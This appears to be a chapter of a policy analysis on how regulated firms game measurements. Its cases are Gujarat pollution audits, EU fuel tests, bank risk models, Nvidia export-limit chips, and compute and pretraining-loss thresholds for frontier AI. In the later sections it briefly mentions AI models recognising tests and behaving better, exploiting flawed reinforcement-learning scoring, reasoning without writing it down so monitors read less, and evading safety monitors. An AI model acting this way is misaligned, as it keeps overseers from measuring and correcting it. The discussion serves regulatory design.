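The audit example assumes that audits are accurate, but environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat often failed to reveal what factories were doing. Highly polluting plants had to hire and pay a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 on average, which suggests auditors skipped many of the measurements.

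*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

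Near the end of the trial, the engineers took measurements at plants in both groups, which gave the following shares of readings within the legal limits:

| | According to auditors | According to engineers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors concealed about two-thirds of the violations. They also tended to choose numbers that would not attract attention. For airborne dust, they reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

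Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the reformed system. This makes it unlikely that the old reports were wrong because the auditors were incompetent, or that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

In the earlier example, false reports can remove most of the benefit of audits. Suppose audits reveal only a share t of the effort a developer left out. The developer's best response falls from 2q to 2qt, and the regulator's loss under its best rule becomes 30 − 9t². The loss is 21 with perfect audits and 30 with no audits. If audits miss two-thirds of the violations, as in Gujarat, it is about 29. Because each audit then induces less effort, the regulator also finds fewer audits worth doing. At the reformed system's rate of false reporting, the loss would be about 23.

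Plants under the reformed system cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest fifth, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This pattern fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times. The plants seem to have responded to the penalties they could expect rather than to the legal limit.

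Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The emissions estimate is less secure than the reporting estimate because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the emissions estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but the two-year experiment may have been too short to show whether the engineers would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

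The regulator also cooperated with the trial. The Gujarat agency approved the changes and was part of the research team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, one of the trial's funders. An agency that did not want to find more violations could have blocked the reform.

### Cars that saved fuel mainly in the test

Accurate measurement is not enough if a company can prepare specially for the test. In 2007, the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. It began enforcing the limit in 2012 and tightened it until 2015. A laboratory test on a kind of treadmill determined each car's official carbon dioxide emissions and fuel consumption, which are proportional to each other. No manufacturer met the limit when the EU announced it, and if they had all left their cars unchanged, they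 would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared the test results with fuel use on the road. The data came from a Dutch fuel-card company and covered 24 million refuelling stops by 266,000 drivers of company cars between 2004 and 2015. Cars released before 2007 typically used 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than in the test, while cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 cars to less than 4 for 2014 cars. Consumption on the road fell only from about 6.5 litres for 2008 cars to 5.9 for 2014 cars. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

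The test rules let manufacturers tape over the seams of the test car, take off its side mirrors and over-inflate its tyres. Manufacturers could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the sequence of speeds used in the test. The EU had used the same test for about a decade with only a modest gap between test and road results, but the gap grew once fines and taxes depended on the test. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes less reliable when policy makers turn it into a target.

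A company that wants to comply as cheaply as possible will mix real improvement with gaming until an extra unit of each costs the same. Suppose a rule demands 10 units of improvement, x units of real improvement cost x², and g units of false improvement from gaming cost half as much, g²/2. The company then delivers 3.3 real units and 6.7 false ones, at a total cost of 33 instead of the 100 it would spend on 10 real units. To get 10 real units, a regulator would have to demand 30, and it could work this out only by measuring the real improvement separately.

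Gaming misleads a learning regulator in the opposite direction from the ratchet effect. A factory that holds down its output makes a higher target look harder to meet than it is, whereas a manufacturer that games a fuel test makes a stricter limit look easier to meet. A regulator that saw only the test results would conclude that manufacturers had cut fuel use by more than a third in eight years. It might then demand further cuts, but manufacturers could achieve much of these by gaming the test again.

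Reynaert and Sallee infer the manufacturers' motives from the timing. They had no comparison group, because every manufacturer faced the rule and had years of warning. But the gap widened for all ten brands they examined separately and under every set of controls they tried, including car model, season, distance driven and car age. By the 2014 models it had grown by 34 to 46 percentage points, depending on the controls. Company-car drivers may use more fuel than other people because their employers pay for it, but this would explain a growing gap only if their driving had also changed.

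The motive is much clearer in the case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which concerned nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, rather than carbon dioxide. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had the software, beginning with the 2009 models, but the agency didn't issue its first notice of violation until September 2015. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

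Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, whereas some AI models can recognise a test without being programmed to. Within a week of its first notice to the company, the EPA announced that it would add checks for software like Volkswagen's to its testing.

Reynaert and Sallee doubt that US regulators could have punished Volkswagen so severely if most new cars had broken the rules. They suspect that European manufacturers gamed the fuel test partly because they felt safe while their competitors did the same. Customers may not have pressed for a stricter test either, because in the researchers' simulations, gaming saved manufacturers so much money that lower prices usually outweighed the harm to buyers from misleading fuel figures. The losses fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions.

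### Banks that estimate their own risk

A regulator that cannot measure something itself may have to ask the company for the measurement. The two-level model assumes that the regulator has, or can get, the information it needs about the developer, and bank regulation has tested this assumption on a large scale. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb some loan losses without failing. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, allowed banks to use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

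This was more than self-reporting, because supervisors had to approve each model and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to check the model against actual defaults every year and correct it if they did not match.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. The banks moved their loans to it in stages, which created a useful comparison. They estimated default risks for both groups of loans, but only the estimates for loans already under the new approach affected how much capital they needed. These are the figures for 2008 to 2012:

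| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated the risk of loans only where a low estimate saved them capital. If they had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for those loans, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on the loans they rated as safer, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky.

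Behn and colleagues then compared banks that had lent to the same company in the same year. Each bank had estimated the chance that the company would default. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected a bank's capital than where they did not. Estimates also tended to be lower at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain.

Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach, so the banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered them. The models underestimated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it, a difference of about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that the banks exploited the freedom the rules gave them, and that their changed incentives made the models less accurate. They do not accuse the banks of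 fraud, so an inspector looking for falsified records might have found nothing wrong.

The new rules also gave large banks an advantage, because only they could afford the required systems. Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. A regulator that relied on AI developers' own risk assessments might similarly favour companies that could afford large assessment teams.

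The study began during a financial crisis, when even an honest bank might have underestimated defaults. But the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans in those years, and the difference persisted through the recovery. Supervisors also tended to approve the best-performing models first, which should have made the estimates under the new approach more accurate. The banks' intentions are still inferred, but the evidence is stronger than for the fuel tests because Behn and colleagues could compare estimates for the same borrower.

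### How far the lessons carry to AI developers

Cooper et al. and Duflo et al. can identify causes with some confidence because they decided which incentives people faced. But their subjects have little in common with frontier developers. The plants in Gujarat each had less than about $2 million of capital, and most processed textiles. The car and bank studies cover some of Europe's largest companies, with engineers, lawyers and billions of euros at stake, but nobody assigned the rules to these companies at random. The two kinds of study partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The trial shows that changing who pays the auditor can change what the auditor reports, and the records suggest that large companies also take advantage of measurements they can influence.

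In all three field studies, researchers found the problem by comparing the official figure with one the regulated company did not control. They used the engineers' readings in Gujarat, fuel purchases in the Netherlands and actual defaults in Germany. Comparable information about frontier AI is harder to get because many people use these models through the developer's own servers, so the developer holds the records that would show how a model behaves outside a test. Models with public weights are an exception, since outsiders can run and examine them.

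Serious AI accidents are also much rarer than loan defaults. Behn and colleagues' data included more than 51,000 loans under the new approach in 2008 alone. An annual default rate of 1.8% would mean about 920 defaults, and a rate of 2.5% about 1,280, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Suppose instead that a developer estimates a 1% chance of a serious accident per model release, but the true figure is 2%. The chance of no accident in ten releases would be 82%, compared with 90% if the estimate were right, so a clean record would give the regulator almost no evidence about which figure was correct. If defaults had been this rare, the banks' underestimates might have gone unnoticed for decades.

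The small number of frontier developers makes some of these problems worse. An evaluator that depends on half a dozen companies for nearly all its work has a strong reason not to offend any of them. Random assignment could help, but it requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent US history suggests concern for reputation is not enough without oversight. A government might also hesitate to punish every leading developer at once, as Reynaert and Sallee expect regulators to do when a whole industry games a test.

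Checking is easier with few companies, however. The engineers in Gujarat re-measured only a fifth of the readings, whereas an AI regulator with enough staff could repeat every important safety evaluation. Its checks could also be more exact. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest measurements may differ, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested so that a second evaluator can repeat the test. The regulator would still have to confirm that customers were using the tested version, with the same safeguards.

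Rapid product change also has mixed effects. The gap between test and road grew over about seven years, while manufacturers worked with an unchanged test. If evaluators replace a test often, AI developers have less time to learn its weaknesses. But frequent replacement would make it difficult to spot a growing gap, which Reynaert and Sallee could do only because the official test had not changed. Evidence from actual use may also come too late. Fuel records for a 2010 car were still useful in 2012, when many people were driving it, but a frontier developer may replace a model several times in two years.

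A regulator could avoid part of this conflict by keeping a small set of secret test questions unchanged for several years while regularly replacing the rest. If newer models improved much faster on the published questions than on the secret ones, the regulator would have reason to suspect gaming. The secret questions would have to be kept from developers, which is difficult when evaluators run them on a developer's own servers.

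## How AI companies have responded to numerical limits

Several rules on AI depend on a single number, such as the speed of a chip or the amount of computation used to train a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another, based on how well a model predicts text. A company that knows the limit can look for the cheapest way to stay within it. The longest record of companies doing this comes from chips. Since 2022, the US government has revised its chip rules several times after Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, responded to them.

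### Chips designed around export limits

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, reached both limits, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second.

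A chip could escape the rule by missing either limit. In November 2022, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links and the same processing performance. In March 2023, it did the same with its much faster H100 and called the result the H800. Nvidia's specifications show what it changed each time:

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
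|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

Slower links make training harder, because developers spread a large model over many chips that constantly exchange results. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, using software it wrote to work around the slow links.

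The Commerce Department revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed limit and covered every data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. It also set lower limits of 2,400 and 1,600 for chips above certain levels of performance density, meaning processing performance per square millimetre of chip. Without a density limit, a company could have sold several small chips in place of one large one.

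By November 2023, the specifications of three replacement chips had leaked, and each fell just below a different limit. The H20's processing performance was 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. The L2's was 1,544, against a limit of 1,600. The L20's was over 1,600, but its density was 3.14, and chips in its range needed a licence only at 3.2 or above.

The new limits restricted what Nvidia could sell, since the H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance. But they did not cover memory bandwidth, which often determines how fast a chip can generate answers from a trained model, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. Memory bandwidth became more valuable from late 2024, when developers began selling reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

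In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. That August, Reuters described another Nvidia chip for China, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the new limit of 1,400.

Diplomacy and revenue drove later changes more than chip design did. In the summer of 2025, the US government agreed to license the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue, while Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip with the H100's processing performance and faster memory, for a 25% share. A January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below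 6,500. It also limited a product's shipments to China to half of its shipments to US customers, a limit that companies cannot avoid by redesigning the chip.

The Commerce Department could see how Nvidia had responded by reading a data sheet, which is far easier than working out what safety costs an AI developer. The department still took about a year to restrict the A800 and about 18 months to restrict the H20. In December 2023, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit and it could still do AI, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia then sold the H20 for more than a year, so it would have been right to doubt her commitment.

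The first round was also predictable. A regulator using the two-level model would have asked what Nvidia would build under each version of the rule, and an A100 with slower links was an obvious answer. The department seems instead to have based its limits on the chips already on sale.

Nvidia's behaviour looks fairly myopic. Its three November 2023 chips fell only 1% to 4% below the limits, and a company worried about provoking a stricter rule might have left a wider margin. But Nvidia may have expected the government to tighten the rule regardless, in which case a wider margin would only have reduced its sales.

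### Thresholds for training compute

Lawmakers have also used numbers to decide which AI models need closer attention. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers of models above these thresholds have extra duties, such as testing and disclosure.

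Compute is a convenient but incomplete measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. However, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They studied the EU Act and Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

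Fine-tuning is further training on specially chosen data. The executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, so a developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and then improved it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning makes a statistically significant difference of about 2% to general performance once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They recommend counting it when it uses more than 15%. SB 53 goes further and counts all of the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

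A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a form of model reuse called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A model that would have needed 5×10²⁵ FLOP from scratch might need only 5×10²⁴ with reuse, half the EU threshold. If the original model was also below the threshold, the developer would have no model above it.

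Model expansion starts from a smaller trained model and adds to it, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to build a model that would otherwise have needed about 4×10²⁶.

The last technique uses more compute each time the model answers a question, for example by letting it try many solutions. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. This would be an expensive way for a company with millions of users to avoid regulation, because it would pay for the extra compute on every question. It would be much cheaper for someone who needed only a few very good answers, as a person planning a cyberattack might.

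Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that developers could use to avoid a rule, but they don't show that any developer has used them for that purpose. All four also save money or improve products, so companies would use them even if there were no threshold.

### Why small training runs are not evidence of avoidance

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had assumed much more compute was used. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the count includes reinforcement learning.

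Training runs below 10²⁶ operations do not help establish whether a company is avoiding SB 53 or has found ways to train models with less compute, since both would lead to small runs. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, and even expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶.

Other details weigh somewhat against avoidance. Many of the models used far less than 10²⁶, whereas a company that wanted the strongest model it could train without crossing the threshold would come close to the limit, as Nvidia did. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that Anthropic has also called since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. That would be an odd request from a company deliberately staying below 10²⁶. Also, only "most" of the models are said to fall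 below the threshold, and Anthropic's largest may well have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes in the thread that backslashN started.

With enough data, a regulator could look for bunching, an unusual number of training runs just below the threshold. Auditors in Gujarat reported a similar cluster of dust readings just inside the legal limit. Bunching is harder to detect in frontier AI because there are few runs. Suppose frontier developers complete 12 runs in a year and that, without a rule, a tenth of runs would fall between 80% and 100% of the threshold. Three or more would fall in that range by chance about one year in nine, and four or more about one year in 40. A regulator would need several years of data or very obvious bunching.

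Checking for bunching just below the threshold would also miss a developer that used distillation to get well below it. To detect that, the regulator would need to know how much compute was used for the whole chain of models, including any larger model that supplied training data. Planning documents would also help. If they showed that a team had planned a run of 2×10²⁶ operations and cut it to 9×10²⁵ after lawyers reviewed it, it would be fairly clear that the team was avoiding the threshold.

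The best evidence would come from changing the threshold. If California lowered it to 10²⁵, companies that had been avoiding the old threshold would have a reason to shrink their runs again or rely more on distillation, while companies whose runs were small because of better algorithms would not change their behavior. A comparison with developers the law doesn't cover would help rule out other causes, such as a chip shortage.

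Even if no company avoids the threshold, efficiency gains weaken it. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3×10²⁶ FLOP this year is well above California's threshold. An equally capable model would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3×10²⁵ the year after. To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year. The EU Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can amend the threshold and designate models below it.

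### A proposed limit on pretraining loss

A measure closer to what a model can do might go out of date more slowly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes basing a limit on pretraining loss. He intends developers to adopt the limit themselves, so it would begin as an industry standard rather than a law.

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The model sees a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text of N tokens is

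L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

so a model that gives the correct tokens higher probabilities has a lower loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e^L. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 41% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%. Developers measure the loss on text that they kept out of the training data.

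Pachocki argues that new capabilities, including ones nobody has thought to test, mostly emerge as models get better at this task. Developers can also measure the loss before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as its developer wants. A loss limit could therefore stop a model at an earlier and possibly safer point than a test of the finished product.

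Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction of "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki suggests one suitable milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

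The limit might be needed soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's strongest internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with about 17 months at the older rate, and 0.68 in about four months. The US government took a year to respond to the A800, so a regulator working at that speed would probably miss the whole range.

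Some of the acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI used a small set of its own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, but expresses doubt that it is.

### What a loss limit would stop

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models and explaining why he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. He shows how much this can matter by comparing four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

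| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.90, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Changing the number would not help, because any loss limit that stopped o3 would also stop GPT-4.5. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

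These examples come from a period when pretraining was improving slowly. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of its progress came from the later stages of training. Loss has fallen quickly since then, so a limit would now restrict more of what drives progress. But 机器之心 notes that OpenAI's scores on the capability index have not accelerated as much as its loss, so a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

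In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on the capability index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If other developers' models behave the same way, a loss limit would slow progress by about half at most. The margin of error is wide, with 35% to 75% of progress continuing. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, which weakens the objection about OpenAI's use of code.

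### Moving effort to reinforcement learning

Ivanov's data come from companies that were free to improve pretraining, so his estimate is open to the Lucas critique. Under a limit, companies would probably put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover. For this reason he says "at most" half, and he says he is unsure how well the trend would hold if pretraining were capped.

Suppose a company divides 100 units of compute between pretraining, p, and reinforcement learning, r, and that capability is √p + √r. An equal split gives the highest capability, 14.1. If a rule then limits pretraining to 25 units and reinforcement learning stays at 50, capability falls to 12.1, a drop of 15%. But if the company moves the 25 spare units to reinforcement learning, capability is 13.7, only 3% below the original level. A regulator that assumed the company would leave reinforcement learning at 50 would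 expect the limit to reduce capability by more than four times as much as it does.

Kaplan predicts such a shift, according to 机器之心. He expects that companies would use smaller, cheaper pretrained models and do more reinforcement learning on them, and that they might even move ordinary text prediction into the second stage, where it would not count toward the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, consider it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

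Kaplan also argues that the shift would make models less safe. A model learns to exploit any flaw in how a reinforcement-learning task is scored, and Anthropic uses thousands of these tasks. He supports this argument with an audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training. The average misalignment score fell with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and then 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

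That is weak evidence for a general rule. It covers four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The audit also compares models that differ in size rather than in amount of reinforcement learning. Stronger pretraining has a safety drawback too. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read, though Kaplan thinks better monitoring models can compensate. Without a comparison that varies pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, it is unclear which poses the greater risk.

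### Gaming the loss and comparing companies

The fuel tests gave carmakers a reason to make their cars look better than they were, whereas a loss limit would give AI developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. That is usually easier because a system can hide a capability but not fake one, as in Bergemann and colleagues' model.

The formula for loss makes it easy to hide how capable a model is. If a model gives a probability of zero to a token that occurs in the text, its loss is infinite. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would therefore have an infinite loss, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but much smaller changes would be enough. If a model gave the correct answer a probability of one in a billion instead of one in two on one token in every thousand, each of these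 tokens would add about 20 to the total loss. The average loss would rise by 0.02, which is equivalent to about seven weeks of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

Some choices with the same effect would look like ordinary engineering. Kaplan mentions changing how a company ends its pretraining run, or training a model to do something other than predict the next token. Larsen and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether a new training objective or an unusual way of dividing text into tokens counts as gaming. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making it worse. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results.

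Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would catch the worst cases if they could read the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities came back.

Honest companies would also find it hard to compare their models' losses. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. One company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and reports 0.90 per token, while the other uses 1,300 tokens and reports 0.69. A rule against losses below 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and OpenAI researchers replied that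 an adjustment would be easy.

The choice of text also matters. OpenAI's losses of about 0.7 to 0.9 and Anthropic's of about 0.2 to 0.3 come from different private datasets, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. An unusual advantage of using it to test for a limit is that a company that secretly trained on it would lower its own loss and reach the limit sooner. But companies would be tempted to avoid training on similar text.

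### Unused progress and the problem of commitment

A loss limit stops companies from training better models, but they can still discover how to train them. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a growing stock of methods that nobody is using yet. If a company broke the agreement or the participants relaxed it, models could improve very quickly. Another developer could also steal the methods.

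An overhang makes commitment harder over time. A company that breaks the limit soon after it takes effect gains a small lead. A year later, the company and its rivals could each apply a year of unused discoveries at once, so each has more reason to fear that another will move first. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into better pretraining methods. In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers to limit the compute that companies spend on AI research, or to make them wait before using new models. Larsen and colleagues point out that these rules also create overhangs, either of unused compute or of finished models waiting for use.

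They still support a loss limit, even in its simplest form, as long as a reasonable third party administers it. A temporary delay has some value, and companies could amend the standard as problems appeared. They consider a loss limit worse than other ways of slowing AI development, but harmful only if it displaced those other ways.

### Combining several measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures, which according to Faisal are a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company's score on the index would still rise if it moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

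How a rule combines its measures matters as much as which ones it includes. Suppose developers set a loss limit of 0.90 and an index limit of 140. If the rule stopped only models that crossed both limits, all four OpenAI models would pass, because GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit, o1 and o3 cross only the index limit, and GPT-4o crosses neither. If crossing either limit were enough, the rule would stop every model except GPT-4o. The chip rule of October 2022 required a chip to cross both of its limits, and Nvidia escaped it by changing one specification.

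The stricter form has a drawback, since it stops GPT-4.5, which was less capable than o1. An index limit of 140 on its own would have sorted the four models correctly. But a developer can calculate the index only after it has paid for all the training, when it has the most to lose from a decision to stop. Loss gives an earlier but less accurate signal. One compromise would be to inspect a model more closely if its loss is low, and to use the index to decide whether the developer may go ahead.

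A limit on the index that applied only at release would have missed Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026. That model, which Anthropic was already using internally, scored 186.3, while the company's best released model scored 179.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, according to 机器之心. These evaluators could test such models before release. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit.

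## What disclosure and testing laws reveal about developers' responses

The US government could find the speed of Nvidia's new chips on a data sheet, but it has no such document showing how carefully a company tests its AI models or how often the company loses control of one. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some of this information. A regulator can learn from these laws only if the companies know the answers and have to give them truthfully.

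### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most duties on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and at least one model above the law's compute threshold. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it would then apply. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

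When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

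New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed a law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require an annual audit by an independent third party.

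The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show it another way. The safety chapter also asks signatories for a framework, and they must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy.

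| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
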